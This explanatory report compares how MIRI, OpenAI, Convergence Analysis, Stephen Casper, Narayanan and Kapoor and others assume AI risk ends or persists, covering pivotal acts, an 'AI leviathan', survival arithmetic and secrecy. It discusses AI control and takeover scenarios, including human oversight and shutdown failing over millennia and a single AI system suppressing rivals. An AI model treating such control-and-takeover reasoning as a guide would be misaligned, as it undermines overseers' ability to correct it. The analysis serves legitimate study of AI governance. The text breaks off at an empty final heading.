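# Does AI risk end or have to be managed forever? What developers, safety groups and governments assume in their stated strategies

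## What an endgame assumption is and how to find one in a public strategy

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI, 2017), a nonprofit, feared that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe from which humanity never recovers. It reasoned backward from good long-run outcomes to an event that had to come first, an "end to the acute risk period". OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* also lists an "irrecoverable loss of human thriving" among the possible failures of AI, but the company declines to work backward from end states. It proposes to move forward in small steps, testing as it goes.

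An endgame assumption is what a strategy takes for granted about whether, how and by whose action the danger from advanced AI ends. Strategies differ on this, though the fear of that danger is widely shared. In 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, three of the leading AI companies, signed a one-sentence statement that placed the risk of extinction from AI beside pandemics and nuclear war. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a paper on the race to build advanced AI, opens with that statement. OpenAI also says in *Planning for AGI and beyond* that it will act as if the risks are existential.

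Organisations seldom write down their endgame assumptions. Convergence Analysis, a research group, has urged people in AI governance to make their "theories of victory" explicit. A theory of victory describes the end state they want and a believable way to reach it. The group would also like someone to map the theories that different actors state or imply. An endgame assumption is slightly broader, because it can also be the view that there is no end state.

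### Three expectations

A decisive exit is a one-time event or achievement after which catastrophic AI risk is low and stays low without the same effort. Smallpox is a parallel, since the virus no longer circulates anywhere and health services have stopped vaccinating the general public against it. In *The Principles of Disease Elimination and Eradication*, Walter Dowdle reports that a 1997 workshop reserved the word "eradication" for a permanent, worldwide reduction to zero after which nobody has to keep intervening. Under the workshop's definitions, a country with no measles cases has achieved only "elimination", because it has to keep vaccinating or the infection returns. Similarly, a developer that makes one model safe but has to do the work again for the next has passed a milestone and is still managing the risk.

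Indefinite management means continuing to work to keep AI risk tolerable, with no expected date or condition for stopping. Aviation safety works this way, and accident investigation offices stay open even after a year without a fatal crash. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), an analysis of how AI catastrophes might come about, names aviation, nuclear energy, medicine and finance as fields that built up standards, regulators and professional habits for handling hazards. It cautions that past adaptation does not settle whether institutions will adapt well enough in a particular case. OpenAI also borrows from aerospace and nuclear power, stacking defences so that an accident happens only if every layer fails.

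Temporary management means keeping risk down until a named later event, such as solving alignment, ends the danger. A fire crew does this when it holds a line until rain comes. The crew doesn't make the rain, and it doesn't plan to stay for years. MIRI's more recent position, set out in its 2024 strategy update, is also temporary management. MIRI wants governments to halt progress toward smarter-than-human AI until humanity understands such systems far better and can keep them away from malicious or careless people. The word "until" makes the halt temporary, but if nobody can predict when those conditions will be met, it will look the same as a permanent halt for a long time.

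AI risk eventually ends under both decisive exit and temporary management. An organisation planning a decisive exit works to bring about the event that ends the risk, while one planning temporary management works to keep everyone safe until that event happens. The same organisation can do both.

These categories describe what people expect, and those expectations can be wrong. Dowdle notes that the campaigns to eradicate malaria, yellow fever and yaws failed, and that a disease that seems impossible to eradicate today may no longer seem so once someone invents a better tool.

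### Terms that the strategies share

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do most intellectual work about as well as people, though organisations define the threshold differently. Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual work.

Alignment means making an AI system reliably pursue what its developers or users intend. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) distinguishes it from control, which means monitoring a finished system and stepping in where necessary. The distinction matters for whether AI risk can end, because alignment work could conceivably be finished, whereas control lasts as long as the system runs.

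A frontier developer is a company that trains models at the edge of what AI can currently do. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) defines that edge by capability, with no fixed threshold, so it moves as the technology does. Training compute is the amount of calculation used to make a model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single arithmetic steps such as an addition or a multiplication. The largest training runs probably passed 10^26 FLOP in 2025, according to Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*, which takes the figure from the expert report named in its title. Lawmakers can write a number of FLOP into a rule more easily than a level of capability.

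Existential risk is the risk that humanity dies out or permanently loses most of its potential.

### Five questions for every document

1. Does the organisation name a condition under which the danger is over? MIRI did in 2017: some technology, which it expected people to develop with the help of AGI, would close the period of acute risk. OpenAI names none, and treats the first AGI as one point in a series of ever more useful systems. A condition as vague as "until it is safe" counts for little, because nobody could tell when it had come true.

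2. Who or what brings the end about? MIRI's answer in 2017 was a project with a technical lead over its rivals, strong secrecy, trustworthy leadership and a close understanding of its own system. OpenAI writes that no single organisation can make AGI safe. That fits a world without a final act, though it would fit an exit by treaty just as well.

3. What happens to the safety apparatus afterwards? The apparatus is the evaluators, inspectors, monitoring teams and legal powers. After an eradication, Dowdle writes, control programmes can cease. The 2017 MIRI plan is less tidy. It puts a long stable period after the exit, in which people might still have to solve the full alignment problem for fully autonomous systems, only without the rush. An emergency can end while the research carries on.

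4. Does the organisation recommend one-time or irreversible actions? If one act settles the matter, a large gamble on that act may be worth taking. If the danger comes back with each new system, the ability to correct a mistake next time is worth more. MIRI's text contains both attitudes: it sought a decisive end to the acute danger, and it warned that irreversible decisions about the long-term future would go catastrophically wrong if people made them under time pressure.

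5. Do budgets, deadlines and powers run to an end date? Eradication campaigns, in Dowdle's account, accept higher short-term costs and constant urgency in return for a limited duration. A strategist who expects an exit from AI risk might spend in the same way, and a legislator who expects one might write an expiry date into a law.

The answers may conflict. MIRI's 2017 plan includes a clear way for the danger to end, but its budget looks like that of any growing charity. MIRI asked donors for between $625,000 and $1.25 million, planned to hire around ten research staff over two years, expected its spending to rise from about $1.9 million in 2017 to $2.8 million in 2018, and wanted a year and a half of reserves. It based these figures on how fast it could recruit, not on a date for the end of the danger.

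### Where the documents mislead

Organisations write strategies for an audience. MIRI set out its 2017 reasoning in an appeal for donations, where a plan with an end point is probably more persuasive than one without. OpenAI's safety page reaches customers, officials and critics, and in *A response to OpenAI’s “How we think about safety and alignment”*, MIRI complains of "doublespeak" in what the company tells these readers about the pace of AGI development.

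The wording of a strategy can also change. OpenAI's page discusses GPT-2, an early language model that the company at first held back for fear of misuse. *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, by Zvi Mowshowitz, quotes an older version of the page, in which OpenAI said its thinking at the time led to caution "disproportionate" to the apparent power of the systems. The page now describes "outsized caution" as a source of safety lessons and adds "initially" to the statement that OpenAI did not release the model. These edits replace a near admission of a mistake with a description of a useful exercise.

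A reading of a strategy needs a date because people change their minds. Stephen Casper argued in an earlier post that the acute period of risk must end if AI is to go well, but in *Reframing AI Safety as a Neverending Institutional Challenge* Casper denies that there is a decisive moment to plan for. OpenAI calls its own page a snapshot, though in this case the view lasted. In July 2026 the company paused internal access to a model that had failed in ways its tests had missed, then restored limited access after adding safeguards. It concluded in *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) that the episode had reinforced the value of iterative deployment, its practice of releasing successively stronger systems and learning from each.

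People within an organisation can also hold different views. A footnote to MIRI's 2024 update attributes to two of its leaders, Nate Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky, the view that humanity should not attempt technical alignment at its present level of cognitive ability and should first make people smarter. The halt that MIRI asks of governments does not require anyone to share that view.

A strategy that states no endgame is weak evidence that the organisation has none, because it may have one and prefer not to publish it. In MIRI's *Two clarifications about “Strategic Background”*, the writer tells a reader who had asked for a promised explanation that some of the topics were sensitive and that the staff had gone back and forth on how to discuss them.

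Looking only at actions and ignoring words doesn't avoid these problems. Casper argues from actions that much of the AI safety community behaves as if solving alignment were enough. A commenter on his post rightly objected that if "the community" means the people who work on alignment, the fact that they work on it proves nothing. The commenter also listed actions that point the other way, including MIRI's own move from technical research to governance. Anyone who picks the actions after settling on a reading will find support for it, which is a reason to put the same five questions to everybody.

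### The test against rival explanations

A choice supports one reading of an organisation's strategy only if the organisation would have been less likely to make that choice under the opposite assumption. Suppose a reader thinks an organisation is equally likely to expect a decisive exit from AI risk or indefinite management of it. The organisation then makes a choice that had an 80% chance if it expects an exit and a 70% chance if it expects indefinite management. The reader's confidence in the exit reading should rise only from 50% to about 53%. If the chance under indefinite management had been 10%, confidence should rise to about 89%. These figures are invented, and nobody can measure such chances for a real company, but they show why a choice can fit a reading perfectly and still be weak evidence for it.

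The end of routine smallpox vaccination easily passes the test, because health authorities who expected to manage the disease forever would almost certainly have kept their main protection against it.

GPT-2 is a harder case because insiders disagree about it. OpenAI says it held the model back because it then believed AGI would arrive in a sudden leap, and that all it could do was practise for that moment. Miles Brundage, who worked at the company then and later led its policy research, rejected this account. According to Fortune (2025), he called the launch "100% consistent" with iterative deployment, since OpenAI had released the model in increments and shared lessons at each step. OpenAI would probably have been cautious at the start under either account, so its initial caution supports neither. The later releases slightly favour Brundage's, because a company practising for a single moment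 had less reason to put out larger versions and report on each. Even so, they are mainly evidence of how fast OpenAI expected AGI to come. They don't show whether it expected the danger to end, since danger that builds up gradually could still end one day.

Commercial and political motives may also explain what an organisation does without either assumption. A company that sells access to its models has to release models, whatever it believes about the end of the danger, so a release alone supports neither. Casper makes the related point that the leading companies mostly present catastrophic risk as a problem of alignment, a framing that happens to favour the firms that would build the aligned system and profit from it. Governments often create agencies with no closing date out of administrative habit, so a permanent AI office is weak evidence that its founders expect a permanent danger.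 Stronger evidence comes from choices that go against an organisation's interests and that it would have had little reason to make under the other assumption. For example, a company might give up revenue to keep a system secret until a final release, or a ministry might accept an expiry clause.

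## The two assumptions argued openly: existential security and a challenge that never ends

Convergence Analysis and Stephen Casper openly state opposing assumptions about whether AI risk will end. Convergence Analysis thinks AI governance has to reach a state in which the danger is practically gone. Casper expects no such state and wants people to organise for a struggle that never ends.

Both draw on the history of nuclear weapons. Convergence Analysis observes that the world has never become secure against nuclear war, because deterrence works only while the nuclear powers behave rationally. Casper observes that the technical problem is more or less solved, since the weapons reliably destroy cities when their owners want them to, and that the danger persists because of institutions. They agree that the danger has lasted some eighty years, but Convergence Analysis treats this as a failure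 that should not be repeated with AI, while Casper treats it as normal for a dangerous technology.

### Why Convergence Analysis wants an end state

Convergence Analysis defines existential security as a state in which the existential risk from AI is negligible and will stay so, if not forever, then at least until people have had time to plan the future carefully. The group considers the objection that managing risk is a continual process in which the risk never becomes negligible. It replies that this approach is adequate for ordinary hazards but not for existential ones, because if some real chance of catastrophe remains year after year, catastrophe is all but certain eventually.

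A theory of victory therefore needs an end state that lasts, and the group asks for an expected time to failure of several hundred or several thousand years. Humanity must also keep its options open, which rules out a perfectly safe tyranny. The strategy for getting there has to be plausible, unlike a plan to persuade every AI company to stop voluntarily and at once. It also has to include actions that somebody can take. Hoping for an unforeseen technical barrier doesn't meet that requirement, even though such a barrier might turn up. Finally, the theory should hold up whether advanced AI comes soon or late and whether alignment proves easy or hard, so it may consist of several plans for different circumstances.

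The group expects that a shared picture of the end state would reveal when people working against one threat at a time are undoing each other's efforts. People who cannot yet choose a theory can favour measures that serve several, such as raising public awareness of the risk.

Convergence Analysis assesses three candidates without choosing one. The first is an international moratorium on AI above some threshold. The second is defensive acceleration, in which defensive uses of AI stay ahead of offensive ones. The third is an "AI leviathan", a single well-controlled AI system, or an agency equipped with one, that prevents everyone else from building dangerous AI. As a precedent, the group cites Bertrand Russell, who suggested just after Hiroshima that the United States use its brief monopoly on the bomb to impose disarmament on almost everyone else, by war if necessary.

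A leviathan would solve the enforcement problem, but its builders might never be able to correct a mistake they made. The writer Samuel Hammond has proposed a "bounded" version that stays under human control. The group replies that such control might weaken enforcement and would give malicious or unwise people something to exploit.

Convergence Analysis also argues that a leviathan isn't worth building if the chance that the first such AI has bad goals exceeds the chance that a moratorium would succeed without it. This rule compares a chance of failure with a chance of success. If failure is equally bad either way, it should compare the two chances of success instead. Suppose the AI has a 30% chance of bad goals and the moratorium has a 20% chance of working. The rule rejects the leviathan, even though the leviathan has a 70% chance of avoiding bad goals.

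### What small yearly risks add up to

The claim that a lasting risk ends in catastrophe is easy to check. Let *r_t* be the chance of an existential catastrophe in year *t*, given that none has happened before. The chance of surviving *T* years is then the product

(1 − *r_1*) × (1 − *r_2*) × … × (1 − *r_T*).

The yearly risks in this table are illustrative, since nobody knows the real ones.

| Yearly risk | Chance of surviving 100 years | 1,000 years | For ever |
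|---|---|---|---|
| Constant 1% | 37% | 0.004% | 0 |
| Constant 0.1% | 90% | 37% | 0 |
| 1% at first, halving smoothly every ten years | 86% | 86% | 86% |
| 1% divided by the number of the year (1%, 0.5%, 0.33%, …) | 95% | 93% | 0 |

When the yearly risks are small, the product is close to *e* to the power of minus their sum. In the halving case, the risks of all future years add up to about 0.15, so the chance of survival is about 0.86. If the yearly risk stays constant, however small, the sum grows without limit and the chance of survival shrinks towards zero. Management can therefore succeed in the long run only if the yearly risk keeps falling fast enough for the sum to stay finite.

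A risk that falls too slowly fails this test, as the last row shows. In that row, though, the chance of survival would take roughly 10^30 years to drop to one half, which is a reason not to take "for ever" too literally.

The arithmetic supports Convergence Analysis's view that a steady level of risk isn't good enough, but it doesn't show that risk management must reach an end state. If institutions halved the risk every decade, their work would never end, but humanity would still keep most of its future.

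The group's standard is also looser than its argument. If the yearly risk is constant, the expected time to failure is one divided by that risk, so a risk of 0.1% a year gives an expected thousand years. That meets the requirement of several hundred or several thousand years, but humanity would have only a 37% chance of lasting the full thousand years. The definition allows this because security only has to last long enough to plan. Security of that sort is temporary management, and somebody has to use the time to find something better.

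A single yearly figure can also overstate long-term risk. Suppose there is a 50% chance that AI poses no existential danger and a 50% chance that it poses a 1% danger every year. The risk in the first year is 0.5%. Projecting that figure forward gives less than a 1% chance of surviving a thousand years. The true chance never falls below 50%, because of the 50% chance that AI poses no danger. The projection wrongly treats doubt about whether the danger exists as a risk that recurs every year.

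### Casper's case against planning for one moment

Casper argues that if AI transforms the world and humanity survives, either one coalition will monopolise the technology or it will spread. He thinks a monopoly is unlikely because global power structures are complex and hard to overthrow. In the 1940s, nuclear weapons could have given one country a form of global control, but no country achieved it.

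Casper argues that solving alignment would not end the danger, because once powerful AI spreads, some of its developers will almost inevitably be malicious or reckless. An aligned system does what its operator wants, and some operators will want terrible things. Alignment would be enough only if everyone in control were reliably benevolent and no catastrophe could arise from the combined effects of many systems on society. He adds that progress on alignment can increase the danger, because it speeds up development and makes AI more useful to people who mean harm.

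He also distrusts plans for one critical moment because the people who make them have a poor record of foresight. He writes that past AI safety research agendas dealt with problems quite unlike today's main ones. His priorities are more capable governments, more transparency and accountability, and better preparation for disasters, all of which would help whenever trouble came. Preparation is the clearest sign of what he assumes, because it helps only if some disasters are survivable. Someone who expected AI's arrival to bring either ruin or salvation would have much less reason to fund it.

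In the comments under Casper's essay, one reader objected that the challenge would last "a few decades at most". The reader expected that a far more intelligent successor to present-day humanity would then be in charge and today's institutional problems would be obsolete. Casper replied that the disagreement depended on whether human institutions would lose control to a small regime. He thought this unlikely and warned that people can use expecting it to justify harmful acts. The reader answered that no takeover was necessary, because people can solve most coordination problems by being smarter.

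Both positions have a gap. Greater intelligence helps when people have failed to find a bargain that would suit them all, but it helps less when they want incompatible things, and it may make them better at attacking each other. Casper gives reasons to doubt a global monopoly in the near future, but a struggle that never ends would require institutions like ours to still be running things centuries from now, and his reasons don't establish that they will be.

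Another commenter accepted that people may ignore good safety practices but argued that they are still worth inventing. The commenter gave the example of high-containment laboratories, which are worthwhile even though some virologists do risky work under inadequate precautions. Casper agreed that such protections are worth having but complained that the leading companies and their allies give alignment more attention than its usefulness deserves.

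### Resilience without a finishing line

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, also favour institutions over a single technical solution, but they are far less alarmed. In the Knight Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they compare AI to electricity and the internet and expect its economic effects to unfold over decades. They don't claim to know what comes afterwards and see no use in guessing. They argue that people at the start of the Industrial Revolution could sensibly prepare for an industrial world but could not have predicted computers.

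In place of an end state they offer resilience, which they define, following the scholars Marchant and Stevens, as the capacity of a system to deal with harm. A resilient society assumes that shocks will come and acts beforehand to limit the damage. Narayanan and Kapoor sort the policies into four groups:

- protecting the foundations of democracy, such as a free press and fair labour markets;
- building the capacity to respond, through research funding, transparency rules and technical expertise in government;
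- measures that help whatever AI turns out to be, such as early warning systems, incident reporting and protection for whistleblowers;
- measures that spread AI and its oversight widely, such as open model releases, more competition and several regulators instead of one.

Policies of the last sort create a dilemma. Wide access strengthens the defenders if AI is a normal technology, but makes everything worse if AI becomes a superintelligence that nobody can control. The Knight Institute essay recommends pursuing these policies cautiously and being ready to change course. Changing course is hard after an open release, because nobody can recall a model once others have downloaded it.

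Narayanan and Kapoor reject policy based on estimates of existential risk. They argue that an insurer can count past car accidents and a poker player can calculate the odds, but AI catastrophe has neither a useful record nor a precise model. This is a good objection to any particular figure for yearly risk, but not to the general result that any constant risk above zero makes catastrophe almost certain eventually. They could reply that the risk may be zero, because they consider catastrophic misalignment speculative.

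They oppose the alternative, nonproliferation, which means limiting who can obtain powerful AI through measures such as export controls, licences or bans on openly released models. They argue that it depends on a single barrier, which one leak or one cheaper training method could break. In the Knight Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026), they reply to the writer Derek Thompson, who had argued that AI's dangers justify exceptional government powers. They write that governments did not have to rebuild the nuclear nonproliferation regime every few years, but AI will not be the last digital technology with both helpful and harmful uses. If each new one calls for similar controls, they argue, a targeted response becomes a permanent expansion of state power.

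Narayanan and Kapoor draw their evidence that resilience works from computer security. For years, automated tools have found software flaws on a scale no human could match. Anyone could download these tools, but they were used mainly by defenders, who have better access to their own systems. Narayanan and Kapoor admit that earlier transitions were painful, and that schools, hospitals and power grids are poorly defended now. They also admit that the United States government is bad at the work resilience demands. Legislators have to fund that work and many agencies have to cooperate on it, whereas a president acting alone can restrict companies. This admission is awkward because a strategy with no end date depends on governments doing the work well for as long as the danger lasts.

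### Which ways of surviving need permanent success

The philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, in *AI Survival Stories*, ask how humanity could still be here after a few thousand years. They describe four ways:

- scientific barriers prevent AI from becoming extremely powerful;
- humanity bans the research that would make it so;
- powerful AI has goals that give it no reason to destroy humanity;
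- people reliably detect and disable any system that does have such a reason.

The paper calls these four "survival stories" and treats them as layers of protection, so that humanity survives if any one of them holds. To protect humanity, a story has to hold for a very long time, and some take more work to sustain than others.

If nature makes extremely powerful AI impossible, that scientific barrier would keep humanity safe from it without any upkeep, such as treaties or inspections. But the usual reasons for expecting a barrier are less reassuring. For instance, a shortage of human text for training may slow progress for decades, but the authors doubt that it affects what happens over millennia.

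A ban has to be maintained constantly. It lasts only if the parties have no strong reason to break it, and the rewards for breaking it would be large. Cappelen and colleagues think serious accidents might persuade governments to agree on a ban, as the Hindenburg disaster turned people against airships. But they know of no accident that has influenced decisions about a technology for a thousand years.

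This route has a disturbing consequence for safety work. In the paper's hypothetical example, a safety technology stops an AI from destroying a small city in 2030. Because nothing terrible happens, nobody bans further development, and in 2040 a stronger system defeats the same technology and destroys humanity. The paper doesn't conclude that people should let accidents happen, but it does suggest that anyone who puts their hopes in a ban should prepare to make political use of the accidents that occur.

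Even if engineers get the goals of one generation of AI right, that gives no protection from the next generation unless the benign systems also prevent people from building others. In the paper's thought experiment, very intelligent systems have no interest in people and leave the Earth. AI companies would then go back to work and try to build systems they could exploit, and those might be dangerous. Benign systems that prevented this would be a leviathan, with the same risk of a mistake that nobody can undo.

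Reliable oversight is the most demanding of the four. Human supervisors miss things and shutdown switches can fail, so a small risk remains each time, and these risks accumulate over thousands of years. Cappelen and colleagues accept that AI may help improve the safeguards, but they expect safety and danger to advance unevenly, with periods when a new capability outpaces the protections against it. In terms of the survival product, the yearly risk may fall on average but still jump from time to time, and the sum of the yearly risks stays finite only if those jumps become smaller or rarer quickly enough. Once a system is safe, its developers are also tempted to give up a little control over it in return for a lot more power.

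The paper roughly estimates the chance of destruction by multiplying the chances that each of the four layers fails, given that the earlier ones have failed. If every layer has a 50% chance of working, the chance of destruction is 6.25%. At 90% it is 0.01%, and at 10% it is about 66%. The paper treats 5% as a reasonable minimum for the chance of destruction. These estimates cover thousands of years, so a reader who trusts human oversight for the next two decades should give it a lower chance of working here.

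### Whether the lasting problem is AI

In the earlier post, when he still thought the acute danger had to end, Casper listed five conditions that whoever controls transformative AI would have to meet to end it. They would have to keep out people who would cause havoc, mean well themselves, remain stable over time, keep their systems aligned and be able to survive disasters. Alignment research helps with only one of the five. In his later essay he gives up on the first, because he now expects the technology to spread, so by his own list the danger cannot end.

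A commenter on that post doubted that this was a problem of AI governance. If new technologies keep making irreversible destruction easier, the commenter argued, the problem is how to govern the world at all, and the solution need not involve AI. In the commenter's view, solving alignment would remove one danger and give humanity an unknown amount of time to find a general solution before something else went wrong. Casper replied that many of the tools are specific to AI, such as audits of models and companies, influence over the chip supply, and powers to act quickly against a reckless developer. He left open how much of the problem is specific to AI.

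The exchange matters for reading a developer's strategy because a company may expect to finish the task of building AI that doesn't turn against people and still expect the world to remain dangerous. Convergence Analysis allows for the same distinction when it notes that the best plan against AI risk may not be the best plan against existential risk as a whole. Advanced AI might help protect humanity from nuclear war or engineered diseases, in which case a ban that removed the danger from AI would also delay that protection.

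## MIRI's pivotal act: ending the danger with one limited AI

In December 2017, MIRI published the kind of theory of victory that Convergence Analysis asks for. It reasoned backward in eight steps, from a good outcome in the distant future to research that people could start immediately.

### The chain of 2017

In MIRI's order, each link depends on the one after it.

1. Good long-run outcomes. Humanity works out what the best future would be, for all sentient beings, and brings it about. MIRI thought that people could say very little about such a future with confidence.
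2. A stable period. People need time to improve their knowledge and judgement before they settle anything permanent.
3. An end to the acute risk period. Nobody can reflect at leisure while some developer might soon destroy the world.
4. A risk-mitigating technology. Somebody has to use it to end the acute risk period. MIRI wrote that several future technologies might serve, and named none.
5. Task-directed AGI, meaning a system that carries out set tasks instead of acting autonomously in the world. MIRI expected AGI to arrive before any other technology that could end the danger. Developers would then have it do a fairly small set of concrete jobs in science and engineering.
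6. A minimal aligned AGI. The system is aligned and has only the capabilities that those jobs require.
7. An adequate project. Its developers are far enough ahead of their rivals to spend a substantial amount of time on safety. They also know which part of their system works on which problem and how the parts interact, and they make no change that would cost them this understanding.
8. Alignment-conducive research. Leading researchers steer early towards designs that people can understand and align. MIRI expected that most approaches to AGI could not be made safe afterwards without delays of several years.

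The acute risk period is the time in which someone able to build advanced AI could soon destroy the world with it. One careful developer doesn't end it, because the next may be careless, and it doesn't end by itself. Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder, argued in 2022 that restraint by the most powerful actors only delays the danger, because weaker and weaker actors become able to build AGI as hardware and software improve. Participants in the debate over *Reevaluating AGI ruin in 2026* quote and discuss this argument.

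Ending the danger this way leads into the stable period and leaves the final future open. A reader of *Two clarifications about "Strategic Background"* pointed out that MIRI had once hoped to build a "Sovereign", an autonomous AI acting for humanity's good, in a single step, but now planned to build at least one limited system first. The reader complained that MIRI had never explained the change.

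According to the clarification, the list described what MIRI would be "least surprised to see happen in the world" if things went well. Some people had mistaken it for MIRI's own plan. MIRI wasn't trying to build AGI. It worked on the last link so that future developers would be better able to choose a design that people could align.

An exit of this kind could be the most likely route to success and still be unlikely. If humanity has a 10% chance of a good outcome, and this exit accounts for six of those ten percentage points, the chance that it happens and works is only 6%. Yudkowsky later became more pessimistic. In *Discussion with Eliezer Yudkowsky on AGI interventions*, he sees no obvious winnable position. He argues that a handful of coordinated projects could not stop somebody else from building AGI and killing everyone a few months or a couple of years later, and that a handful of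 major governments could not either, unless they were willing to start nuclear wars over it.

### What counts as a pivotal act

Yudkowsky uses the term "pivotal act" for an action that ends the acute risk period or does something comparable. The term was originally defined as an action that will make a large positive difference a billion years later. By late 2021, researchers used it for good events that "upset the current gameboard", either by securing a win or by drastically raising the chance of one.

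Yudkowsky expected people to stretch the term, so he made it a "guarded" one, meaning that using it loosely counts as a serious discourtesy. For example, an applicant for an AI safety grant might propose an easy paper to finish, on self-driving vehicles and unemployed lorry drivers. The applicant could argue that unemployment slows growth, slow growth makes countries hostile, and hostile countries find it harder to avoid an AI arms race. Even if every step were true, the paper would barely change humanity's chances.

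A deck of cards illustrates the threshold for a pivotal act. The aces are superintelligences, red for good and black for ruinous, the other cards are lesser AI systems, and someone keeps dealing until an ace turns up. A card that raises the chance of a red ace from 10% to 90% is pivotal, while one that raises it from 50% to 51% is highly desirable but not pivotal. A joker that stopped anyone from ever drawing an ace would be momentous, though not necessarily good. Nate Soares, who then led MIRI, would have considered it a disaster, since Soares (2018), in *2018 update our new research directions*, calls a future in which humanity never builds AGI a tragedy comparable to extinction.

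In a shuffled deck, the chance that the first ace dealt is red equals the share of aces that are red, however many other cards there are. Dealing more slowly delays that ace but doesn't change the odds, unless somebody uses the time to change the cards. Likewise, a delay of a few years is not a pivotal act on its own, but it can become one if the people who gain those years have a plan that needs no more time than that.

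Some critics disagree and expect safety to come from many small improvements, in roughly the way that forty cards that each added one percentage point would raise the chance of a red ace from 50% to 90%.

### Fifty researchers at 10,000 times normal speed

One example that accompanies the definition of a pivotal act leaves the danger in place at first. Developers have an AI that is capable of advanced engineering, but they have kept it from modelling human minds in any detail. They ask it for a device that scans human brains and runs them as software. They then upload fifty researchers and run them at 10,000 times normal speed. In one calendar year the group does

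50 × 10,000 = 500,000 researcher-years of work,

and each member lives through 10,000 years of thought.

Half a million ordinary researchers could match the uploads' total in a year, but each would have only a year to think. This matters if alignment is a serial problem. Soares suspects that it partly is, because researchers cannot resolve some confusions until they have resolved others. Each upload could do a century of thinking in less than four days, so the uploads would not have to hurry even if a rival project were a year away from AGI.

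The uploads might still fail to solve alignment, and until they succeed the world is neither safe nor destroyed. In this report's terms, the act begins a period of temporary management with much better prospects. So only some pivotal acts would also be decisive exits.

The extra speed helps theory more than experiment. If a computer took a week to train a model, the uploads would experience the wait as about 190 years, unless the computer ran faster too. This limitation is less of a problem for MIRI, which expected progress to come from better concepts. Researchers who had to test their ideas on large models would gain far less.

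### Building no more than the task needs

MIRI wanted the first AGI to have only the capabilities needed for the pivotal act, because each additional one gives developers more to align and adds another way to fail. It also wanted the system to be heavily over-engineered for safety. Some readers thought MIRI was recommending a bare minimum of safety work because they misread "minimal aligned AGI" as "minimally aligned AGI".

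One reader asked whether developers could leave a known flaw in a system and run it only at a scale where the flaw didn't appear. *Two clarifications about “Strategic Background”* replied that a developer who had to rely heavily on this would be in "a really bad state". MIRI preferred a system that never searches for dangerous solutions to one that searches for them and is blocked. It also wanted the design to fail safely if the system turned out much smarter than intended.

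MIRI wanted a system just capable enough to end the acute risk period. That minimum is good evidence that its strategy assumed an exit, because someone who expected to manage AI risk indefinitely would have had no reason to choose it. Safety alone requires no minimum, since a rock with "2 + 2 = 4" painted on it is perfectly safe. The upper limit on what the system can do doesn't show the same assumption, because ordinary caution would explain it, just as it explains why software engineers give a phone app only the permissions it needs.

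### Secrecy

The adequate project in the 2017 chain keeps its research closed, and in November 2018 MIRI announced a similar policy for itself. It would keep most results internal unless staff decided to release them, usually because they expected a specific safety benefit. MIRI's *2018 in review* (2019) describes this "nondisclosure-by-default" policy as covering its research overall, though at least one new recruit, the programmer Edward Kmett, kept his work open.

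Soares gives several reasons. MIRI was in a hurry, and explaining unfinished ideas takes time. Its research aimed at "deconfusion", which means learning to think about a subject without constantly talking nonsense by accident, and he doubted that half-confused thoughts would help outsiders much. Similarly, Michael Faraday filled notebooks with observations on electromagnetism, but most scientists could wait until James Clerk Maxwell had turned them into equations. Researchers also reported shying away from ideas that might make AI more powerful, and thinking more freely in closed retreats.

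The fear behind that reluctance was that a good theory of alignment might also speed up AI. Soares compares two possibilities:

- The theory might resemble interval arithmetic, which keeps track of the errors in a calculation and does nothing to make it faster. MIRI should then share its results as widely as possible.
- It might resemble probability theory, which helped people to discover modern machine learning. Publishing would then be much riskier.

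He thought it very hard to tell in advance which kind of insight the research would produce. If AGI was very close, the risk mattered less, because new theory would hardly have time to influence how people built it. MIRI's staff disagreed about how close AGI was, and he didn't want a policy that was safe only if time was short.

Most of these reasons would appeal equally to someone who expected to manage AI risk forever. Soares mentions, for example, that start-ups also work in secret to stay focused. His wish to keep the option of giving a finding to selected groups, such as those with a strong security mindset and a commitment to the common good, fits the 2017 chain better. If every developer will need protection from every new system, there is more reason to publish. The policy is weak evidence that MIRI expected AI risk to end. It is better evidence that MIRI expected a deadline, since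 Soares wanted the concepts ready before anyone built AGI.

He predicted that secrecy would do MIRI substantial harm by making it harder to hire, raise money and get outside criticism. MIRI's year-end fundraiser brought in about $2.5 million in 2017, $950,000 in 2018 and $600,000 in 2019. Secrecy may have contributed to the fall, but 2017 was a boom year for cryptocurrency, and that year's total included about $764,000 in ether from Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of Ethereum. MIRI's willingness to accept the expected harm suggests that it sincerely believed in the policy, but doesn't show which endgame it had in mind. By late 2020 MIRI had concluded that the research directions it began in 2017 were moving too slowly to offer significant hope.

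### A lead over rivals, and a high bar for other work

A project that is a year ahead can spend months checking that its system is safe and still finish first. Companies also want to be ahead for commercial reasons, so a developer's wish to lead is weak evidence of its long-term plan for AI risk. MIRI had no AGI to sell, so commercial motives don't explain its interest in a lead.

Developers who expect an endless series of releases can also use a lead, because it gives them time to test each system. But they need a new lead for every generation, while a pivotal act requires one project to be far enough ahead only once. Safe Superintelligence, a company founded in 2024 around a single release, would also need that kind of lead. MIRI's interest in a lead therefore fits a plan to end the risk somewhat better than a plan to manage it indefinitely, but it isn't decisive.

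MIRI also placed little value on work that was merely helpful. In 2018 it left persuasion and field-building to others. Soares agreed that outreach could do a great deal of good, but argued that most people motivated by AGI safety were already doing it and that MIRI was better suited to the core technical problem. Any organisation might divide the work this way, whatever it believed about whether the danger would end.

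The threshold in the definition of a pivotal act is more revealing. A charity that wanted the most good per dollar would rank a one-point improvement in humanity's chances below a forty-point one, but would pay for both if it could. Treating the small improvement as different in kind makes sense if one event decides the outcome and most partial efforts achieve nothing. Self-interest may also have played a part, since a small institute of theorists has its own reasons to believe in breakthroughs. However, in a footnote to the 2017 chain, MIRI also recommends spending some of the world's resources on less likely routes to a good outcome.

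### Who should act

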